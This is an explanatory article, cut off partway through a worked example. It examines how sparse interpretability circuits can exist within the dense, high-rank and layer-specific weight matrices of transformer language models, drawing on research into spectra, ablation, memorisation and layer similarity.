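# How sparse circuits fit with dense, layer-specific weights in transformer language models

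## What are circuits and weight matrices, and why do they seem to conflict?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The network stores what it has learned in weight matrices, tables of numbers that each turn one vector (a list of numbers) into another. Training sets these numbers, of which there are millions or billions. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the algorithm the network runs. Researchers in the field typically describe a circuit, which is a small diagram of the model parts, and the connections between them, that researchers think produce one behaviour, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

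Circuit diagrams have few parts and arrows, while weight matrices have almost no zeros. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* as a gap between the sparse causal explanations researchers want and the dense computation in which they have to find them.

### The parts of a transformer

The model splits its text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that still serves as a standard test subject, each vector has 768 numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position, a running total to which every layer adds. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains an attention block and then an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a plain two-matrix neural network), so the stream after layer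 $i$ is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Every block takes its input from the stream through a matrix ("reading") and adds its result back through another matrix ("writing"), and what one layer has added stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

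An attention block consists of several heads, which move information between token positions. Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices produce scores for how much position $i$ should draw on each earlier position $j$, and a softmax function turns the scores into proportions $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, fix what the head copies and where in the stream it lands:

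$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its result separately to the residual stream. Each head works in a narrow subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions, of a stream that may have thousands.

The MLP block works on each position alone. Its input matrix computes a set of numbers from the stream, a nonlinear function $g$ acts on each number separately, and the output matrix carries the results back. The numbers just after $g$ are the neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the block as a sum over neurons:

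$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(k_u \cdot x)\, w_u$$

Here $k_u$ is the pattern that neuron $u$ responds to and $w_u$ is the vector it adds to the stream when it responds. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so each layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score per vocabulary token, and the softmax turns those into probabilities.

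In Ferrando and colleagues' notation, each of these matrices has a layer index. Layers 3 and 4, for example, each have their own query, key, value, output and MLP matrices, and the architecture doesn't require the two sets to be similar. GPT-2 Small stores these weights in 48 matrices, four per layer. A single MLP input matrix has 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million.

### Rank and basis

Two properties of a matrix matter here, and two small examples are enough to show both:

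$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Matrix $A$ turns the vector $(x, y)$ into $(x+y,\ x+y)$. The output always lies on the diagonal line, so $A$ can output only one independent direction. The number of independent directions a matrix can output is its rank, so $A$ has rank one. Any rank-one matrix has the form $u v^\top$. It measures how much of the direction $v$ the input contains and outputs $u$ scaled by that amount. For $A$, both $u$ and $v$ are $(1,1)$. Matrix $B$ turns $(x, y)$ into $(2x+y,\ x+2y)$, which can be any vector in the plane. Its rank is two, the highest a 2-by-2 matrix can have, so $B$ has full rank. Neither matrix contains a zero, yet their ranks differ, so the number of zeros in a matrix doesn't determine its rank.

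A basis is the set of directions that serve as axes when one writes vectors and matrices down. Take the two diagonals, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, as axes in place of the usual ones. $B$ stretches the first diagonal by 3 and leaves the second alone, so in the new basis it reads

$$B'=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and half its entries are zero. $A$ becomes a matrix with a single nonzero entry, a 2 in the corner. The maps themselves have not changed and neither have their ranks, but a count of zeros gives a different answer in each basis.

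In a transformer, the choice of axes is partly free. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, the numbers in the model's matrices would change but its behaviour would stay exactly the same. The stream therefore has no privileged basis. MLP neurons do have one, because $g$ acts on each number separately and a rotation there would change the output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used neurons as units than when they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which is the same block measured one matrix later.

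### Features, and tools for finding them

A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activations (the vectors it computes on a given input) that represents something identifiable, such as "inside a quotation". Many neurons are hard to interpret as single features because they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

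The sparse autoencoder was the first widely used remedy. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. It is a small separate network that takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer vector of feature activations,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

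where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. A second matrix then rebuilds $x$ from $f$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many features active at once, so each input ends up as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock.

An autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the model, but not how the MLP turned one vector into the next. That step is hard to trace because interpretable features are typically combinations of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder avoids this difficulty by imitating the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and is trained to produce the MLP's output through a wide layer of units that are mostly off. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to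 a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives what they call a replacement model. Their largest version for an 18-layer model matched the original's top next token on half of a diverse set of prompts. A circuit traced in the replacement model may therefore not hold in the original, so they ran perturbation experiments on the original to check.

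Researchers now dispute whether they need such stand-ins. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons have one main meaning. A standard example of a neuron with arbitrarily combined meanings is one in an image model that responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reads it as a detector of pointed objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, after managing to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons in 2023. For the newer Qwen3-32B the estimate is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work a solid advance but warns that the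 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cautions that understanding some of what a neuron does does not guarantee understanding all of it.

### Circuits and how researchers test them

Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the computation behind a behaviour. Its nodes are units such as neurons or features, its edges are causal influences between them, and both may change between inputs.

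Papers differ considerably in what they count as an edge. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), an edge is a nonzero entry in a weight matrix, which exists whatever the input. The smallest possible MLP circuit is then one neuron that reads one coordinate of the stream and writes to another, which makes three nodes and two edges. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, an edge is the activation of one feature times its effective connection to another, computed for a single prompt. Two circuits with the same number of edges can therefore represent different amounts of the model if they use different definitions.

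The standard test is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the model and seeing what changes. Mean ablation fixes a unit at its average value over some dataset, so the unit stays at its typical level but carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation sets the unit to zero, which is simpler but can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. With either method, ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary.

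Arora and colleagues ran both on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and their measure $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They score a circuit $C$ against the full model $M$ and against a version with every node ablated, $\varnothing$:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

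with each $m$ averaged over examples. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per task, tested on 40 others, and came close to 1 with about 200 neurons. When they ablated those neurons and kept the rest, the preference almost vanished.

The formula measures how well the circuit's output matches the model's. A high score does not guarantee faithfulness in the stricter sense, that the circuit reflects what the full model actually computes. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier work in which similar pruning methods reached good performance on vision tasks in networks with random weights, which had no learned mechanism to find.

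### Three kinds of sparsity

Much of the apparent conflict between sparse circuits and dense weights comes from using the word "sparse" for three different properties. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active on few inputs. Circuit sparsity means that each feature connects to few other features. Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are zero.

If the features are taken to be the neurons and the coordinates of the stream, sparse weights make circuits sparse too, because a zero weight means there is no connection. Sparse activations don't guarantee sparse circuits. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the training objective of an ordinary sparse autoencoder reduces the number of active features but does nothing to simplify the computation that links one set of features to the next. As an analogy, its companion post notes that a Python function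 with five arguments is much easier to understand than one that really uses tens of thousands. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs are an example of sparse activations without sparse circuits. Their transcoders have between 300,000 and 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at a given token position, yet the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges before pruning.

Ordinary language models, including mixture-of-experts models, are weight-dense. Mixture-of-experts models run only some of their blocks on each token, but Gao and colleagues class them as dense because nearly all their stored weights are nonzero.

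The size of a task circuit is another separate quantity. Two hundred neurons may be enough for verb agreement even if each has thousands of nonzero connections. Yan and colleagues describe a case of this in earlier work, which split MLP matrices into rank-one components by singular value decomposition, a standard method that yields as many components as the matrix has rank. A handful of components recovered the model's prediction, but each read from and wrote to nearly every coordinate, so the circuit had few nodes but many edges.

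### Four puzzles

With these terms in place, the conflict splits into four puzzles that need separate answers.

In an ordinary model, almost no entry in the weight matrices is zero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. A circuit diagram is readable because it shows only a few connections. If its arrows stand for weights, the diagram omits nearly all of them. Examining the weights one by one does not help much either. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of individual weights can be explained on their own in models trained to be sparse, but not in dense models.

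The matrices have high rank. One arrow between two features needs only a rank-one component, which reads along $v$ and writes along $u$. A full-rank 768-by-3,072 matrix is a sum of no fewer than 768 such components. If a behaviour depends on only one or two of them, it is unclear what the hundreds of others do during that behaviour and why they do not disrupt it.

Each layer of a transformer has its own weight matrices, with separately learned numbers. A circuit diagram often shows a single signal travelling from an early layer to a late one. In the model, one matrix writes that signal and a different matrix reads it, and each layer in between adds output from its own matrices. The architecture doesn't require a direction to have the same meaning at layer 2 and at layer 10. There is also no obvious place in the weights to look for the repeated pattern that a simple algorithm might be expected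 to leave.

Circuits also use only a small part of a model. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a string, though in a model they had trained to have mostly zero weights. Circuits in ordinary models are bigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and about 459,000 MLP neurons, Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons are fewer than one in two thousand (their count leaves out the attention heads). Ameisen and colleagues' pruned graphs often keep hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges for a single prompt, but still leave out nearly all of the model.

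### The case that small circuits are artefacts

One response is that the puzzles have no solution because the circuits are not real. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) offers the best support for this view, arguing against the whole programme of explaining models part by part. The essay does not call circuits artefacts, but one more step would extend its argument to that conclusion.

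Hendrycks and Hiscott start from file sizes. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The ratio is at least a billion to one. They argue that if so short an account captured what the model does, one could presumably build a model that was orders of magnitude smaller and more efficient. They quote Geoffrey Hinton making a similar point about image recognition, that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long before neural networks. On this view, the weights are dense largely because they handle the long tail of cases that no simple rule covers. A compressed account loses those cases, which are also where the safety risks tend to lie.

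They also cite disappointing results. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but on a second dataset it responded most strongly to quite different sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

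A further claim is that if the model has no short description, then any short description that passes its tests does so because of how the tests were set up. The researcher picks a narrow task, a unit of analysis, an ablation method and a pass mark, then searches a huge number of subgraphs for one that passes. Gao and colleagues, who are on the other side of the argument, share part of this worry. They write that circuits built on learned features may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's true mechanisms. The pruning results on random networks also show that such a search can succeed even when there is no learned mechanism to find.

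The argument is weakest where it moves from the whole model to a single behaviour. The billion-to-one ratio is evidence against a paragraph that explains everything a model does, but a circuit for verb agreement is only meant to explain one behaviour. A terabyte of weights could in principle hold a vast number of small mechanisms, each with a short description, even if the complete list were far too long for anyone to read. The Chinchilla result fits that possibility about as well as it fits the sceptical one, because a partial mechanism still counts as a mechanism. The results on random weights are harder to dismiss because they bear directly on single circuits.

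## How dense, how high in rank and how different between layers are trained weights?

Ordinary training produces dense weight matrices, because each entry starts as a small random number and gradient updates almost never move it to exactly zero. The typical size of an entry varies. In Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, *LegoLM* (2026) measured standard deviations from about 0.007 in late MLP layers to about 0.020 in early attention matrices. Rank and the difference between layers are harder to measure than density, because each has several definitions in use, and these give different results.

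### Singular values and effective rank

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a weighted sum of rank-one components:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The input directions $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions $u_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along $v_k$. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The matrix $A$ from the previous section has singular values 2 and 0, and $B$ has 3 and 1.

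Counting nonzero values tells one little about a trained matrix, since noise alone can make it full rank, as *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) points out. Most studies therefore use a softer measure. Effective rank takes each singular value as a share of the total and computes the entropy of the shares:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

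Effective rank equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and equals the full rank when all singular values are the same. For $B$ it is about 1.75. Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, which gives 10/9, or about 1.11. Other researchers count how many components hold 90% of the summed squares (the "variance"), which is 1 for $B$. All three measures reasonably describe the same full-rank matrix, so it makes little sense to compare numbers across studies that use different measures.

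Some evidence favors the entropy version. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model with a penalty that concentrates the spectrum (the set of singular values). Cutting each matrix down to its effective rank preserved the model's quality, and cutting further degraded it sharply. Stable rank misses this threshold because it can stay near 1 when one singular value is much larger than the many others the model still uses.

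### What the spectra look like

The natural baseline is a random matrix. When the entries of a large $m \times n$ matrix (with $m \le n$) are independent random numbers with standard deviation $s$, the Marchenko-Pastur law puts its singular values between

$$s\sqrt{n}\,\big(1-\sqrt{m/n}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt{n}\,\big(1+\sqrt{m/n}\big)$$

An MLP input matrix in GPT-2 Small is 768 by 3,072, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is one half and the largest singular value of a random matrix of this shape is only about three times the smallest. Such a matrix has full rank before training, with no singular value close to zero. For a random square matrix, the range of singular values starts at zero. Since weights have high rank from the start, their spectra are informative mainly where training has changed them.

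*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B with this law. In the attention blocks, the query, key and value matrices all had a group of singular values well above the random range, while those of the attention-output matrices mostly fell within it. Pythia's MLP matrices had singular values both below and above the range. In Llama, the matrices that read into the MLP had values below the range, but the matrix that writes out of the MLP did not.

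The outliers' input directions overlapped strongly with the main directions in which the layer's activations vary on real text (above 0.5 in BERT's 768 dimensions), which suggests that the outliers are learned structure. The bulk of the spectrum overlapped much less. Training can still have shaped a matrix whose spectrum looks random, because it can rotate the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ without changing any $\sigma_k$. However, the attention-output matrices also showed little overlap, apart from a few large components in one of Pythia's later blocks.

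The matrices of single attention heads are narrow, but they use nearly all of their available rank. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that every head matrix in GPT-2 Small has the maximum rank of 64. The mean effective rank is fairly close to 64, although some heads fall noticeably short, especially in their output matrices.

Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, set the rank of the weights beside the rank that a text makes use of. A head's attention scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices, $W_Q^\top W_K$. Lee computed the singular values of this product for every head in five models, and then those of the attention scores the heads produced on 256-token extracts from five books, including Darwin and the King James Bible. These are the median numbers of components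 needed for 90% of the variance:

| Model | Dimensions per head | Query-key weights | Attention scores on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

The weight spectra are not quite as flat as Lee says, since a perfectly flat spectrum would need 58 components out of 64, or 116 out of 128. But the gap between the columns is large in every model. Lee's explanation is that the inputs on any one text occupy few dimensions, and that the spare capacity lets the same head work in very different contexts.

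I see two limits on how far this result supports small circuits. First, components that capture 90% of the variance do not necessarily reproduce 90% of the behaviour. With ten components kept, the attention proportions at a typical position still changed by a total of 0.31 to 0.46, out of a maximum of 2. Second, Lee computed the score spectra one text at a time. The few active directions plausibly change with the context, but a spectrum pooled over many contexts would test this more directly.

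Spectra also change with depth, so a single rank figure for all of a model's weights would hide differences between layers. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) looked at pretrained models that share an architecture family but differ in size, language and training text. The overall magnitude of the matrices that write to the residual stream grew almost linearly from early layers to late ones, while their spectra became narrower.

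### What happens when researchers cut the rank

An early result suggested that a model might need only a few components of each matrix. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced LASER, a method that replaces selected matrices with low-rank versions, keeping only the components with the largest singular values. This often improved a model's performance without further training. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) notes that LASER works best on MLP matrices in fairly deep layers, and that where it corrected an answer, the full model had often predicted a generic word. In that paper's account, the deleted components held loose associations between common words, which competed with the answer that fit the context.

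Sharma and colleagues searched for the best LASER settings for each model and dataset, so their result shows that removing some components from some matrices improves performance on some tasks, not that language models have low rank in general. In a less selective test, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size into ten equal groups, deleted one group from all the matrices of one type at once, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Deleting the largest tenth made predictions much worse for every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting groups of smaller singular values did steadily less damage. In the MLP matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle.

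The random baseline explains this. No singular value in an MLP matrix starts near zero, so a very small one is a result of training rather than a leftover. Training has shrunk that direction relative to the others, and setting the value to zero changes the learned ratio between them.

Staats and colleagues found that deleting the smallest singular values from BERT hardly changed its accuracy on yes-or-no questions if they fine-tuned it afterwards, but sharply reduced accuracy if they had fine-tuned it first. They use this difference to reconcile LASER, which involved no fine-tuning before the deletion, with other work that found small singular values to be essential.

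Another way to test how much rank a model needs is to penalize high rank from the start of training. With a moderate penalty, *Spectral Weight Decay* reduced mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by only 1.10%. So perhaps half of the effective rank in a model of that size results from ordinary training and isn't needed for the task. Half of a finished model's components can't necessarily be removed without harm, though, because the model was trained to work with them in place.

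### What fills the matrices

Many of these components seem to hold things that only a few inputs need. The best evidence is from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, who took apart the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public. They used a different basis from the singular vectors. From about 20 million tokens of text they collected the activations entering each matrix and the gradients arriving at its output. The main directions of the activations, $v_j$, and of the gradients, $u_i$, then give a grid of rank-one components:

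$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

Each component has a score $\lambda_i \mu_j$, the product of the gradient strength along $u_i$ and the activation strength along $v_j$. The score approximates the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the model's average error rises when that part of the matrix changes. Components that many inputs share score high. The loss on a memorised passage can be very sensitive to particular components, but these differ between passages, so their curvature averaged over the data is low.

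In three late layers (23 to 25), Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-scoring components until they held 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero in the matrices that read into the MLP. The model had been able to recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards recited 3.4%. On memorised historical quotations the figure fell to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

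| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy problems | 66–74% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its recall of facts fell most for the rarer kinds. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive dropped by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed.

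The edit raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) from 19.0 to 22.8. A cut based on singular values instead of curvature suppressed recitation about as well in the 7B model, though it did worse on the quotations in a 1B version. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit removed most of the recitation while leaving the matrices at full rank, able to output as many directions as before, so rank does not measure how much a matrix has memorised.

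This partly answers the question of what the hundreds of other components do while a circuit runs. Some of them store particular facts and passages, which are useless on most inputs. But the evidence covers only the MLPs in three layers, and it sorts components by how widely they are shared across inputs. It doesn't identify what each one does.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can store. They trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, some of them on uniformly random data. Random data has no patterns, so a model can only predict it by storing it. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, could store about 56 megabytes.

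The constant depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from experiments with synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on small transformers with random labels and got about 0.78. For LoRA adapters, small low-rank additions trained on top of a frozen model, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. These figures are all capacities, and a model trained on ordinary text need not fill its capacity with memorised text. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual examples less once the data exceeds what they can store and they begin to generalise.

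Even so, the capacity matters for Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression. Random strings have no short description, so any part of the weights that stores such material cannot have one either.

### How much layers differ

Most experiments on whether layers differ delete or reorder the layers of a trained model. In 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* deleted one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial, while deleting any other caused a barely noticeable loss in performance. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, which kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Models with more layers were more robust.

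It is tempting to read this as evidence that the layers are nearly interchangeable. The residual stream gives a reason not to. Suppose one layer adds $f(x)$ to the stream and the next adds $g$. In the normal order the result is $x + f(x) + g(x+f(x))$, and with the layers swapped it is $x + g(x) + f(x+g(x))$. The difference is

$$\big[g(x+f(x)) - g(x)\big] - \big[f(x+g(x)) - f(x)\big]$$

Each bracket is the change in one layer's output caused by the other layer coming before it. If neither layer depends much on what the other adds, both brackets are close to zero and the swap is harmless, even if $f$ and $g$ have nothing in common. A swap therefore tests whether two layers interact, while replacing one layer with a copy of the other tests whether they do the same job.

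*No Free Swap* (2026) separates interchanging two layers from replacing one with the other. Interchanging is generally milder, since both layers still run. The two tests gave almost the same result in models with absolute position embeddings, but replacement did more damage in deep, well-trained models with rotary embeddings (the newer method of marking token positions). So the older swapping results probably overstate how similar layers are, particularly in recent designs.

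Models are also less robust to larger rearrangements. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), swapping single layers of a conventionally trained model did little harm except at the input, but accuracy fell quickly as the swapped blocks got longer. After swaps of eight-layer blocks from the middle, the model did no better than chance on a reasoning task.

Middle layers seem to share a format. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) ran them in reverse or random order, and performance degraded gradually. Both versions did better than skipping those layers, so the layers could still contribute when their inputs came from different layers than usual. The paper concludes that middle layers use a common representation space but perform different operations on it. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) ran a block of four middle layers a second time, with no further training, and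 scores on simple reasoning tasks went up. That would be unlikely if the block's output were in a format it couldn't use as input.

None of these experiments examines the weights themselves. *DOCS* (2025) argues that this is necessary because each layer's output is the next one's input, which makes activations similar across layers even when the matrices are not. Its index compares the matrices directly, using cosine similarities between their vectors. Compression studies offer indirect evidence. *LegoLM* tried to build all of Mistral-7B's transformer weights from one shared list of values, but failed at every list length it tested, and attributes this to the layers' different scales. *Share Your Attention* (2025) rebuilds the layers of pretrained models from a small set of shared matrices, with separate mixing coefficients for each layer, and adds a correction for what the shared matrices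 miss. These results may not apply to a model trained from the beginning to reuse one set of weights, since it can adapt to the constraint.

### A shared subspace across models

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report a seemingly opposite finding in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed over 1,200 models and concluded that networks with the same architecture converge on the same few directions in their weights, largely regardless of task or random starting point.

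For each layer, Kaushik and colleagues stack the matrices from every model in a collection, subtract an average, and use singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. In 500 LoRA adapters trained on different tasks for Mistral-7B, 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the information. Adapters for nine tasks left out of the analysis originally scored 73.7. They scored 72.3 when rebuilt from the directions found in 450 other adapters, and 55.8 when only 50 others were used. When five image models were rebuilt from a 16-dimensional subspace found without using them, their accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. Collections of 50 Llama 3 8B models and 177 GPT-2 models also had steeply falling spectra.

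The language-model collections are the weakest evidence because they consist of fine-tuned versions of existing models. Models with a common ancestor start with the same weights, so it isn't surprising that they still share directions. The paper's theory covers models fine-tuned from one starting point. It shows that, in an idealised case, subtracting the average removes the shared starting weights and leaves only what fine-tuning changed. The algorithm applied to the real models subtracts a coarser average, so it matches this case only loosely. The changes made by fine-tuning could lie in few directions whatever the rank of the starting matrix.

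The collections trained from scratch are image and 3D-shape models. One collection held nine ResNet-50 image classifiers. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of these, each from directions found in the other eight, and the five models' average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. But the vectors in that test were small convolutional filters, and a 3-by-3 filter has only nine numbers, so there were at most nine directions to share.

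Transformers trained from different random starts look quite different from one another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) aligned the residual streams of such copies of Pythia-70m and found that the rotation between any two was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) trained three one-layer transformers on the same small task. Each solved it in a three-dimensional subspace, but the subspaces were nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of 0.02–0.04. In the small networks of *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), the main weight directions of different copies overlapped no more than random ones would (0.466 against 0.487). This is expected if the residual stream has no privileged basis. Separate training runs can learn the same computation in different coordinates, whereas models fine-tuned from a common parent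 inherit its coordinates.

The universal-subspace result gives almost no information about how the layers within one model compare, because Kaushik and colleagues find a separate subspace for each layer and compare that layer only with its counterpart in other models. Layer 5 could share its directions with layer 5 of every other model and have none in common with layer 6.

### How firmly each property is established

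Density is the best established of these properties but the least informative, since it follows from how training works and a change of axes can alter it. It is equally certain that trained matrices have full rank, but much less certain how many of their directions matter, because the answer depends on the measure, the type of matrix and whether the model has been fine-tuned. There is good functional evidence that middle layers share a format but are not copies of each other, though direct comparisons of layers' weights are scarcer. The properties are also independent. For example, a model could use the same dense, full-rank matrices at every layer, or a different rank-one matrix with no zeros in each layer.

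## How can a small pathway run through dense matrices that differ at every layer?

When a matrix multiplies a vector, nearly every entry of the matrix affects the result, but most of its rank-one components may contribute nothing on a particular input. This is the main reason a diagram with a few arrows can correctly describe what happens in weights with almost no zeros.

### Which components respond to an input

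Write the matrix of an early layer as a sum of rank-one components and apply it to an input $x$:

$$W_1 x = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x)\,u_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the component's reading direction and $u_k$ is its writing direction. If $x$ is perpendicular to $v_k$, the component adds zero, however large $\sigma_k$ is. So for a given $x$, one component of a full-rank matrix can produce the whole output while hundreds of others add nothing.

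Now let a later layer, with matrix $W_2 = \sum_l \tau_l\, p_l q_l^\top$, act on the result:

$$W_2 W_1 x = \sum_{k,l} \tau_l\,(q_l \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x)\;p_l$$

For two 768-by-768 matrices, this sum has 589,824 terms, one for each pair of components. A term is sizeable only if the input overlaps with what the first component reads ($v_k \cdot x$) and what the first component writes overlaps with what the second one reads ($q_l \cdot u_k$). A small pathway exists when a few of these terms outweigh all the others.

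The formula compares the early layer's outputs with the later layer's inputs. It doesn't compare the two layers' reading directions with each other, or their writing directions, so the matrices don't have to resemble each other.

Real overlaps are rarely zero. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036 (one over the square root of 768). Each overlap is small, but a random input typically overlaps about this much with each of the 768 reading directions, and the squared overlaps add up to 1, so the supposedly idle components would together outweigh the active ones. The argument therefore works only for inputs that concentrate on a few reading directions. Whether a model's activations do so is an empirical question.

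Some features of a transformer make the requirement easier to meet. Stray output along $u_k$ does little harm if no later layer reads from that direction. Each MLP neuron is a rank-one component with a nonlinear function in the middle, and a function like ReLU sets negative overlap to zero. The softmax in an attention head has a similar effect, since a position whose score is a few units below the highest gets almost no attention.

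### A worked example

Take four perpendicular directions of length one:

$$h_1=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)\quad h_2=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)\quad h_3=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)\quad h_4=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

and build one matrix for each of two layers:

$$W_1 = h_2h_1^\top + 2\,h_3h_2^\top + 4\,h_4h_3^\top + 8\,h_1h_4^\top$$

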